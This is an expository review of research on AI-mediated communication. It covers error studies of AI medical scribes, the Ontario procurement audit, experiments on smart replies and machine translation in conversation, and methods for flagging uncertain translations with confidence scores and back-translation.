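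The researchers wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, and passed them through chains of AIs. All ten drifted toward moderate confidence, with the tentative versions becoming firmer and the overconfident ones milder. This agrees with the X-ray test on hedged statements, which matter most here. People who read messages from the ends of these chains rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

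### Medical notes from known conversations

The largest body of evidence on conversation summaries comes from studies of AI scribes, which record a medical visit and draft the note for the patient's file. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. A wrong note can affect treatment long after the visit, when another doctor reads it.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher played the patient and medical residents played the doctor. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, including 88 omissions. One note described an ear examination but omitted which ear was examined.

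The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other, which more often included irrelevant or misplaced material.

A script lets testers know exactly what each person said. But a doctor had edited these scripts for clarity, and people reading aloud interrupt each other less than a parent and a pediatrician do in a real visit. The test took place before August 2024, so the products have probably changed.

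### Medical notes by AI and by people

Error counts for AI notes are more informative when compared with counts for human notes. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans, gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the results in April. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. The AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

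Other comparisons are more favorable to AI. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used recordings of 97 real visits and found almost no difference in overall quality between AI and human notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small trial in which AI notes were better than clinicians' own. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research in emergency departments, describes a comparison of AI with human scribes, who write notes for doctors.

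| Source | Human notes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UW Medicine | 18 clinicians working from recordings of five standardized visits | People better in every case |
| Palm and colleagues | Specialists working from recordings of 97 real visits | People 4.25 out of 5, AI 4.20 |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | Clinicians' notes from normal practice, 18 appointments | People 34.6 out of 40, AI 37.1 |
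| *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* | Human scribes, in a comparison covering 710 visits | About equal for adults, AI worse for children |

Part of the disagreement may come from how much time the clinicians had to write their notes. A clinician who writes from a recording can probably take more care than one with a full waiting room. In the trial that used notes from normal practice, the AI notes had their largest advantages in thoroughness and organization but were slightly less accurate, as one would expect if busy clinicians write short, correct notes.

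Time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the specialists in the study by Palm and colleagues also worked from recordings. There, too, AI notes were more thorough and better organized, but less accurate. All the researchers were affiliated with Suki, the company whose scribe they tested. They screened 930 visits and found 126 usable, after excluding very poor recordings and any that could identify the patient. One specialist wrote all the human notes in each field, so a weak writer could have made the AI notes seem better by comparison. The Veterans study included 11 tools, and a few may do much better than its average.

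The reviewers found invented content in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. They still preferred the AI note more often than the human one (47% to 39%). They could catch inventions by checking the recording, but seem to have valued completeness more. A hospital that chose a scribe by asking doctors which notes they preferred could therefore end up with more invented content.

### The Ontario audit

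Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribe vendors for health-care providers to buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

Supply Ontario had given every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals had reviewed the notes that came back. All 20 approved products had made at least one kind of error:

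- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six did so in both.

These figures count products that failed at least once, so they aren't error rates. Since every vendor used the same recordings, one unclear drug name could explain why many of the twelve failed. But doctors also say drug names unclearly in real visits, and the tools evidently wrote a wrong name instead of leaving a blank.

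The scoring system gave these errors little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still been eligible, because it needed only 371 points overall and no criterion had a minimum score.

The products may perform worse in actual use than these results suggest. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario warns that a vendor could have run a recording through its product several times and sent in the best note, though the audit found no proof that any vendor did. The Auditor General recommends live demonstrations.

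The auditors relied on the evaluators' comments and did not retest the products. Their report is strong evidence of how a public buyer can overlook bad results it already has. It can't show how many errors reach patients' files, because that depends on what doctors do with the drafts. The tests were also done before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025.

### What reviewing doctors catch

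In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked the doctors to check a sample of the scribe's drafts of their own notes. The doctors rated 356 drafts and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and immediate risk of harm if left uncorrected).

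They reported omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks wrongly included or credited to the wrong person in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another reduced a conditional instruction about a medicine to "take for one month", losing the condition, as in the example of the mechanic and the brake pads. More dangerous drafts included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, or left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

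The published paper describes 94.7% of the notes as free from significant errors, meaning that the other 19 of the 356 notes contained an error rated 4 or 5. Only 68% of the 356 notes raised no concerns. Accounts of the study differ because the preprint's abstract gave other figures, with "over 80%" free from significant errors and 2.5% containing a serious one. If the published rate held for all the notes in the pilot, about 400 drafts would have contained a serious error.

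The real number could easily be higher. The doctors had no transcript to compare with the draft, and typically filled in the form about four hours after the visit. Biro and colleagues argue that omissions are probably the hardest errors to notice here. A doctor can recognize a wrong drug on the page, but has to remember a missing symptom without any prompt, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

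The results are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. The residents who had just read from scripts found an average of two omissions per note, while the Davis doctors reported omissions in fewer than one in five notes. But the products were different, and the Davis doctors counted information as omitted only if they would have put it in the note themselves.

How much a doctor edits doesn't reliably show how well they checked either. At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. The unedited notes might all have been good, since two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns, but Taylor and colleagues had no data on whether doctors had corrected the errors they reported. A doctor might also rewrite half a note for style and not notice that a symptom is missing.

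Note length has the same weakness. The emergency medicine review cites a study in which AI scribes were associated with shorter notes, and points out that this could mean either greater efficiency or missing information. A better test would be to remove known facts from draft notes, give the notes to doctors after a normal morning of appointments, and count how many of the facts they put back.

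## Experiments with people who talk through AI

Experiments with people can show what a recipient thinks of the sender after AI changes a message, and whether either person notices the change. Tests of the mediator's output can show only that the message changed. These experiments belong to a field called AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined it in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) as communication between people in which a computer agent acts for one of them by changing, adding to or writing messages to achieve a goal. The definition covers software that suggests email replies, as well as Google Translate, which works for both sides of a conversation. It excludes talking to an assistant such as Siri, which doesn't represent another person.

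These systems give the sender different amounts of control. Someone who taps a suggested reply has read it first, but the fleet manager can't read the translation that the garage receives, so she can't approve it. Many of the experiments used suggested replies or rewritten text, so their results may apply only partly to interpreting.

### When the recipient doesn't know

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly assigned each person to write with or without Google's "smart replies", short ready-made answers that a sender can tap. Recipients couldn't see which messages were smart replies. People offered smart replies sent 10.2% more messages per minute, but their partners did not speed up.

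The researchers randomly assigned who had smart replies, so they could estimate the effect of using them. When a partner used more of them, people rated that partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them. They also wrote more positive messages back, even when the researchers excluded smart replies from the count.

After the chat, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked participants how often their partner had used them. The guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). The more smart replies people suspected, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, regardless of how many the partner had actually used. Suspecting AI use may have made people judge their partners more harshly, but people who already found a partner cold might also have concluded that a machine wrote the messages. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

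A second experiment with 291 pairs varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's ordinary ones did. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none, so the evidence that ordinary smart replies make conversations more positive comes only from the first experiment.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a language model rephrased messages in political discussions to make them more polite and more respectful of the other person's view. Partners rated these conversations more highly, and their positions on policy did not shift systematically. According to the paper, researchers choose the pairs in advance in most such experiments, so the results can't show whether pleasanter messages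 change whom people decide to talk to.

If these results carry over to the garage, the mechanic would like the fleet manager better after an AI softened her complaint. But the ratings measure how people felt about a partner or a conversation, not whether the recipient understood the sender.

### When people find out

According to Chen and Chen, a 2026 study by Zhu and Molnar found that most people who received a personal message did not consider that AI might have written it until the researchers told them, and that they then judged the sender insincere. Chen and Chen also cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people thought a friend had put less effort into a message if AI had helped write it, and were less satisfied with the friendship.

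*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treated a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. That makes sense for a kind message, because the kindness may have come from the software. The same reasoning could protect a rude sender, who might blame the software.

Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. One woman said she almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few people called a partner's use of AI perfunctory or a shortcut, although they all used it for their own messages.

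The mother had asked for advice, which takes some effort, whereas the recipients in Zhu and Molnar's study learned that a machine had written the message. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the feeling that the sender has left the personal effort to it. If so, the fleet manager shouldn't lose much credit for using a translator, since she has no other way to speak to the garage. She might lose more if the mechanic learned that the AI had also added the polite wording.

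### Whom people blame for a bad translation

Knowing that a machine is translating a conversation can help the sender. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested this in *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations* (2014). They had 32 native English speakers exchange typed messages with native Mandarin speakers to trace routes on maps that didn't quite match. Half of the Mandarin speakers wrote in English, and the other half wrote in Chinese, which Google Translate put into English. Separately, the researchers told half of the English speakers that a machine was translating and the other half that their partner was writing in English. Some people in each group were told something false.

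English speakers who believed a machine was translating blamed their partner less for misunderstandings than those who did not (1.28 compared with 1.64 on a 7-point scale). They also had a better impression of their partner (5.21 compared with 4.42). Neither effect depended significantly on whether a machine was really translating.

People's willingness to work with the partner again depended on whether they believed a machine was translating. When the partner was actually writing in English, people who wrongly believed in a translator scored 4.97, compared with 3.27 for people who knew the truth. When a machine was translating, belief made almost no difference (4.02 and 4.00). The researchers suspect that people who expected machine translation were pleasantly surprised by a second-language speaker's English. Each of the four combinations had only about eight English speakers, and Google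 Translate has improved greatly since the experiment, so the exact sizes of these effects mean little now.

The review *Human 2.0?* describes a similar result for AI-suggested messages, where people tended to blame the AI when a conversation failed. Knowing that AI is involved may therefore reduce both the credit senders get for good messages and the blame they get for bad ones.

But people can know that a machine is translating without knowing which words it got wrong. For *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) recorded 19 typed role-plays translated by the version of Google Translate available in mid-2021. One person in each pair wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, a Nigerian language. The roles included a landlord and a tenant with a leaking ceiling. All the participants knew that software was translating.

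One landlord readily blamed the software when it left Igbo words untranslated. Later his tenant wrote, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?" The translation read, "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." The English was good, and the landlord attributed the impatience to the tenant. In another pair, the software mangled a simple request for clarification so badly that the recipient thought the other person was tired of the conversation.

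Robertson and Díaz suggest that people may blame one another more as translation becomes more fluent, because the text has fewer signs that a machine was involved. Recipients are even less likely to notice that a message has been softened, because nothing in it would surprise them.

### Agreeing on names for things

In *Analyzing Misconceptions in Multilingual Computer-Mediated Communication* (2005), Yamashita and Ishida found many misconceptions in real online conversations held through machine translation. A year later, they examined one likely cause, that the two people in a conversation see different texts.

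People who share a language soon agree on short names for things. The fleet manager might first say "the white van with the dent over the back wheel", and the mechanic might answer, "OK, the dented van." By repeating part of her description, he shows that he knows which van she means, and after that both can say "the dented van".

In the 2006 experiment, eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan identified items for each other over several rounds. They did this in English, their shared second language, and in their own languages through a translating chat program. Translation disrupted the repetition because a word translated into the other language could come back as a different one. It disrupted the shortening because the program did not always translate a term the same way. If the mechanic's "dented van" reaches the manager as "the damaged van", she may wonder whether he has found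 a second problem.

Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) report in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that people adapt by varying their words less and adding redundant information. This helps but makes their conversation less natural. Current models can take earlier turns into account, so they are probably more consistent than the 2006 chat program. But each person still sees only one version of the conversation, so neither can easily tell when a name has changed in the other's version.

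### Repairing misunderstandings

Researchers use "repair" to mean dealing with a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding, for example by asking "Which van?" *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of 12 languages in which someone started a repair about every 1.4 minutes. People generally prefer to let speakers correct themselves. But when people talk through a translator, the speaker can't see what went wrong, so the listener has to notice the problem and ask.

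Often the listener doesn't ask. In the role-plays, 236 of the 628 messages caused a misunderstanding or had a translation that a participant later corrected. Robertson and Díaz counted what people did when a message confused them:

| Response | Messages |
|---|---|
| Ignored the confusing part | 60 |
| Guessed the meaning | 21 |
| Asked for clarification | 20 |
| Gave a more general answer, repeated or simplified | 8 |

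These counts are rough because they rely partly on what people mentioned in interviews afterwards. People may also have asked fewer questions than they would in real life, where they could lose a job or a home by guessing wrong.

Ignoring a problem can keep a conversation going, but it can also leave people wrongly believing that they agree. In one role-play, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy, and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, an emergency adrenaline injector. The nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them." The parent took this as an answer about the allergy and moved on. The man playing the nanny said afterwards that he had understood everything, and discovered the mistake only when the researchers showed him the original messages.

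Asking for clarification has its own problems because the question goes through the same software. When translation is much better in one direction than the other, the person who receives the good translations can't see why their partner keeps asking questions. Rephrasing can also change the tone. One man playing a client would normally have written, "Can you please clean the building for me?" After several failed attempts to make himself understood through the translator, he resorted to the ruder "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow."

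### Misunderstandings in live meetings

Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025), in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, recorded video meetings in which people spoke their own languages and read live translations on screen. Two annotators looked for misunderstandings in English versions of 14 two-person meetings. They attributed 36.5% of the misunderstandings to translation or transcription errors, 19.4% to technical problems such as lost connections, and 14.4% to delay. The other 29.7% were the kind that could happen between speakers of the same language.

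In 43% of cases, the speakers showed no sign of noticing. The share was 36% in meetings with a Czech speaker and 53% in the others. Čechovič and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge explains the difference, because many of the Czech meetings were between a professor and his students. A customer calling an unfamiliar garage would share less knowledge with the person who answers.

The total of 222 misunderstandings combines both annotators' lists, so it counts some twice. Many participants also spoke English but had agreed not to use it, so they could probably guess more than people with no common language. The translation software was Whisper large-v3 followed by a small text translation model, so a newer product should make fewer errors.

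Participants complained that the system made errors in the small remarks people use to manage a conversation. It mistranslated questions about who should speak first, sometimes so that they seemed to introduce a new topic. It turned some questions into statements and produced short affirmative sentences in response to any sound, much like the invented "yes" in tests of speech recognizers. These errors are especially damaging because people need questions and confirmations to repair the other errors.

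The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to find the misunderstandings. By their paper's counts, it found 122 (47%), missed 137, and raised 36 false alarms, so 77% of its alarms were correct. (The paper's text swaps these two percentages.) The model had the whole conversation to work from, while a live monitor would have to decide before the conversation was over.

### The errors people miss

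Carpuat and colleagues report that clumsy language usually lowers people's trust in a translation more than a wrong meaning does, although the wrong meaning is more likely to mislead them. They cite a 2018 pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat and a 2020 study by Popović. The role-plays show how this happens, because people judged the translations by whether the English was fluent and the conversation flowed. One Igbo speaker called his conversation smooth, but his partner said she would have been "super frustrated" if the conversation had been real.

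The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues tested how such errors affect decisions. Some visitors saw a clumsy translation, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument, and others saw a fluent translation with a changed meaning. When the changed meaning pointed to the wrong photograph, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong one more often but were no less confident in their choice. Visitors with good Spanish chose about as accurately as they did with correct translations.

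At the end, visitors rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to use the translator again:

| Errors the visitor saw | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|
| Clumsy wording | 2.81 |
| Wrong meaning that could lead to the wrong photograph | 2.90 |
| Wrong meaning that did not affect the choice | 3.00 |

The first two scores did not differ significantly, but both were significantly lower than the third. So misleading errors lowered trust about as much as clumsy wording did, which seems to contradict the earlier studies.

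The likely explanation is that the museum's program told visitors after each choice whether they were right, so those who had been misled found out at once. The parent in the role-play got no such feedback, and outside an experiment people may learn of a mistake weeks later or never. Fluent errors probably damage trust less than they should because people often don't see the consequences.

The differences are small, less than a fifth of a point. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how often people meet each kind. Bad experience alone didn't teach people to find errors. Visitors who lost points because of a wrong meaning were more likely to compare the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those without good Spanish.

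### From written chat to speech

Most of these experiments used typed messages. They are still good evidence about how people interpret wording, because someone who hears "Please hurry up" through earphones has to guess where the wording came from, just as a reader does. They may underestimate how many errors people miss in spoken conversation, since listeners can't go back over the words as readers can.

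Typed chat can't show how people react to a voice. In a live call, the mechanic might hear the manager's real voice under the translation and realize she is angry even if the translated words are mild. A cheerful synthetic voice might instead mislead him further. Chat also doesn't test interruptions, or the pause in which a speaker wonders whether the translation has finished. In the live meetings, some people repeated themselves because they thought the system had missed what they said.

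*Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (2025) cites a study in which people understood more from translated audio alone than from translated audio with video. The paper suggests that the video and the translated voice may not match, as in a dubbed film.

Some experiments with speech also leave out conversation. In *Ouvia* (2026), people recorded a message of 40 to 60 words and then judged a Portuguese translation they couldn't read. They were in a similar position to the fleet manager when she speaks, but nobody interrupted them or answered in real time.

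*Understanding AI interpreting in context* (Matsushita, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what listeners take in. In the experiment, 56 current and former journalists in Japan watched a 12-minute speech in English that Simon Stiell, the head of the United Nations climate change secretariat, gave at a press conference. Half heard a leading professional interpreter's Japanese, recorded at the event. The others heard KUDO AI Speech Translator, a commercial product, as it was in February 2025. The journalists could watch only once before answering ten questions.

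People who listened to the interpreter averaged 4.50 correct answers, compared with 3.71 for those who listened to the AI. The AI group also answered "don't know" more often (17.9% compared with 12.5%). The interpreter group did better on seven questions, the AI group did better on two, and they tied on one. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Question | Correct with interpreter | Correct with AI |
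|---|---|---|
| What did all the G7 countries promise? | 68% | 29% |
| What challenges did Japanese business leaders stress? | 39% | 14% |
| Why should Japan take its climate measures further? | 75% | 54% |
| Why was this a critical moment for Japan's climate action? | 61% | 86% |
| How would climate measures affect Japan's economy? | 25% | 64% |

The last result seems to come from the interpreter's good style. Stiell said "clean energy boom" four times, and the AI translated it literally each time. The interpreter used more elegant Japanese expressions, probably because "boom" sounds informal as a Japanese loanword. Listeners who had heard the literal phrase four times could more easily recognize the correct answer, "Growth of the clean energy industry". In the passage behind the question about the critical moment, the interpreter shortened "national climate plans" to the abbreviation NDC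 after first using the full term, while the AI used the full term every time.

Matsushita attributes much of the AI's disadvantage to its flat delivery, which made it hard for listeners to tell main points from details. That fits the journalists' comments, but the two groups heard different translations as well as different voices. A third group listening to a person read out the AI's Japanese would show how much the voice mattered. The study also compared one exceptional interpreter with one product on one speech, and Matsushita reported averages without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. Even the interpreter's listeners, who were trained to take in speeches like this, answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

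## Should the mediator signal its uncertainty?

People in the experiments above often missed a wrong translation because nothing in it looked wrong. A mediator could warn them, as professional codes expect human interpreters to do. A warning helps only if the mediator can identify which outputs are probably wrong and the people warned can do something useful with the warning.

### Where a confidence score comes from

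The cheapest score comes from numbers the model already produces. A speech recognizer or translation model gives every possible next word a probability, and usually picks one of the likeliest. Software can then average the probabilities of the chosen words:

Sentence score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the probability of each word and n is the number of words. Suppose a recognizer gives nine words of the fleet manager's sentence a probability of 99% each, but is split 50–50 between "not" and "now" for the tenth. The sentence scores 92%, which looks safe. The lowest single probability, 50%, would be a better warning.

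In a cascade, uncertainty can be lost between stages. If the recognizer picks "now", the translation model receives a clear sentence, "I'm now certain", and may give its translation a very high probability. A product that used only the translation model's score would not show that the recognizer had scored another word as about equally likely.

Fluent errors can score high because these probabilities measure how well the words fit the input and the patterns in the training data, not whether they match what the speaker meant. Good translations can also score low. If "van" and "vehicle" are both acceptable, the model splits the probability between them, so neither scores high.

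Another method avoids this problem by producing several translations of the same speech and comparing their meanings. If the manager is unsure in seven of ten translations and certain in the other three, some of them are wrong. "Van" and "vehicle" would count as agreement. The extra translations take computing time, though, and all ten can contain the same mistake, just as most of the products in Ding's test turned "march" into the month.

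Quality estimation models are a third source of scores. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used one, COMET-QE, to score 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Bilingual doctors judged that nine of the translations could cause moderate to life-threatening harm. COMET-QE's scores put two of the nine in the top category, "consistent" with the original, and five in the next one, for translations that keep most of the meaning.

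A fourth method looks at how sensitive the translation is to each word the speaker used. Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, calculate

Uncertainty of a word = Σ |∂P / ∂xₖ|

where P is the probability of the whole translation and the xₖ are the numbers that represent the word inside the model. A large value means that a tiny change to the word would change the probability a lot. The practical advantage is that the software can mark words in the speaker's own language. In one example, their English–German tool marked "blooming", which it had translated with the wrong part of speech, and suggested "flowering" instead.

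The method still finds errors poorly. Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed errors, was 0.19 out of 1 in Sible and Chiang's test, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for two methods based on word probabilities. GPT-4o labeled the mistranslated words, so the exact figures depend on its labels.

### Testing calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. To test this, researchers run it on recorded conversations, have bilingual raters mark each output right or wrong, and group the outputs by confidence. These results for 1,000 turns are invented:

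| Stated confidence | Turns | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 88% | 7 points |
| 75% | 150 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 50 | 60% | 5 points |

The usual summary figure is the average gap, weighted by the number of turns:

0.80 × 7 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.6 points

The table is more informative than the average. This system is overconfident in its highest group, where users are least likely to check.

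Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibrated confidence scores, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Engineers choose the constant that best matches confidence to accuracy on test data, so it may not suit a noisy garage or an accent missing from that data. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) notes that overconfidence on unfamiliar material remains hard to correct, and that confidence scores seem to get less accurate as recognition gets worse. Calibration therefore needs separate tests for different accents, languages and noise levels.

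Confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping users find errors. If a system that is right 95% of the time attached "95%" to every turn, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show which turns were more likely to be wrong.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognizers on 90 three-minute English recordings. Google's recognizer was overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and a word error rate of 24%. AssemblyAI's average confidence of 92% matched its 6% error rate much better, but flagging its low-confidence words found only 36% of its errors.

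Across the nine recognizers, 41% to 55% of flagged words were wrong, and the flags covered 36% to 64% of the errors. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the cutoff for each recording after comparing the transcript with the correct one. They also had to exclude 7,489 words that the recognizers had left out, since a missing word, such as a "not" dropped from "you should not drive it", has no confidence score and can't be underlined in a caption.

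### How many warnings would be right

Suppose a conversation has 200 turns, and the translation contains a serious error in 10 of them. A detector catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190 turns. It gives 8 correct warnings and 19 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its warnings are right. In general,

Share of warnings that are right = E × c / (E × c + R × f)

where E is the number of turns with errors, c the share of them the detector catches, R the number of turns without errors, and f the share of those it wrongly flags. The table varies the numbers. The fractions are averages over many conversations.

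| Situation | Errors in 200 turns | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2 |
| Better translation, same detector | 2 | 1.6 | 19.8 | 7% | 0.4 |
| Noisy call, same detector | 40 | 32 | 16 | 67% | 8 |
| Detector wrongly flags only 2% | 10 | 8 | 3.8 | 68% | 2 |
| Detector catches 50%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 5 | 1.9 | 72% | 5 |

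The second row is a problem for product developers because, as translation improves, real errors become rare but false alarms do not, so users learn to ignore the warnings. Consistent with this, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) report in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* that their software for flagging mistranslated words had an F1 of 0.32 on a weak English–Czech translation model and 0.14 on a strong one.

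False alarms also take time. If people need ten seconds to deal with each warning, the 27 warnings in the starting case add four and a half minutes to the call, and more than three of those minutes are spent on false alarms.

A detector can avoid most false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, as in the last row, but it then misses half the errors. Similarly, the Gemini monitor that searched recorded meetings for misunderstandings was right in most of its alarms but missed about half of the problems.

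### Marked words in captions

The simplest way to warn caption readers is to mark low-confidence words. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with 36 hearing German speakers, who corrected three Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings once. One transcript had no marks, another had wavy red underlines beneath about 4% of the words (roughly six a minute), and the third had them beneath 13% to 21%.

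The marks made no significant difference to how many errors people removed. They removed 47% without marks, 48% with the lighter marking and 45% with the heavier one. With the lighter marking, they were more likely to correct an error if it was underlined, so the marks may have drawn their attention away from other errors. Of the 16 who left comments, ten found the marks irritating and seven said they had started to ignore them.

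Deaf readers can't listen for the right word, so they might value a warning more. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience*, Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues (2025) worked with 24 students aged 13 to 19 at a school for the deaf. The students read captions of lessons in Sinhala through glasses that displayed the text in front of them. The researchers compared four ways to mark uncertain words (a red squiggly underline, an angry emoticon, italics and bold) with no marking.

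The students ranked the underline first and the emoticon a close second. No marking came fourth, ahead of bold, though it was the least distracting option. The underline and italics distracted students less than bold and the emoticon did. One student who helped design the system explained that if she knew which words were wrong, she could lip-read them instead. (She could do that only because the teacher was in front of her.)

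The study measured what the students liked, not whether they understood more of the lesson. Earlier evidence is mixed. According to Kuhn and colleagues, deaf and hard-of-hearing people in several studies liked the idea of marked captions, but some preferred unmarked captions after trying them. One study found that highlighting the words most likely to be correct improved readers' comprehension and confidence, while another found no significant benefit from color-coded text. A caption service could reasonably offer light underlining as an option, but this evidence is too weak to justify turning it on for everyone.

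### Letting the speaker check

A speaker who doesn't know the listener's language can check a translation by reading a back-translation, which is the software's translation of it back into her own language. One sentence in Sible and Chiang's test described Greenland sharks swimming in a leisurely way. Its German translation, put back into English, reads "Greenland swims rapidly along the seafloor", which an English speaker can see is wrong.

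A back-translation can mislead too. The second translation may introduce a new error, or repair an old one so that the speaker never sees it. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, 52 English speakers wrote requests for web forms, such as a hotel booking, and software translated the requests into Czech or Estonian. The participants could reword a request as often as they liked. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a 5-point scale, but native speakers did not rate the translations significantly better. Over the whole experiment, the correlation between participants' confidence and translation quality was only 0.14.

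Rewording the English sometimes fixed the translation. The Czech for "I teach my son English" contained the word for an Englishman until the writer changed "English" to "English language". Another writer replaced "has expired" with "out of date" and got a worse translation, in which the identity card had become obsolete.

Mehandru and colleagues ran a harder and more useful test of back-translation. They asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give each of the 28 translated discharge instructions to a patient. The doctors first decided without help, then 30 saw labels based on the COMET-QE scores and 35 saw back-translations.

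The researchers scored the decisions so that a confident right answer earned the most and a confident wrong one lost the most. The labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it (7.9 to 8.6). But doctors with back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous errors. For a mistranslated instruction about two antibiotics, 94% correctly held it back, compared with 53% of those with labels. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%.

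The 2021 and 2023 results can be reconciled by the quality of the translations tested. Most of the web-form translations were already good, so a back-translation had little to reveal and mainly reassured people. The medical sentences deliberately included many bad translations, so there were more errors to reveal. A back-translation also gives the doctor something to judge, while a label replaces the doctor's judgment with the software's, which is a problem when the software has rated a harmful translation as fine.

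Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each person saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 advice with Spanish translations, and decided whether each was safe to share with a neighbor. Ten were safe and ten were not. People decided once without help and again with one of these aids:

- Highlights marked likely errors in the Spanish text.
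- An explanation, written by a language model, assessed the translation in one or two sentences.
- A back-translation put the Spanish into English.
- A question table listed a few questions about the message, with one set of answers from the original and another from the back-translation.

| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Mental burden (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
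| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 4.94 |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.00 |

Highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve people's decisions, which is unsurprising because they marked words the readers couldn't understand. Explanations led people to abandon more right answers than any other aid did, yet people rated them just as helpful as the question table. The difference between the table and plain back-translation was not significant.

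In most groups, people judged bad translations less accurately than good ones, even with help. Half of the translations in this test were unsafe, far more than a user of a good product would see. A user who has read fifty correct back-translations in a row may stop reading them carefully.

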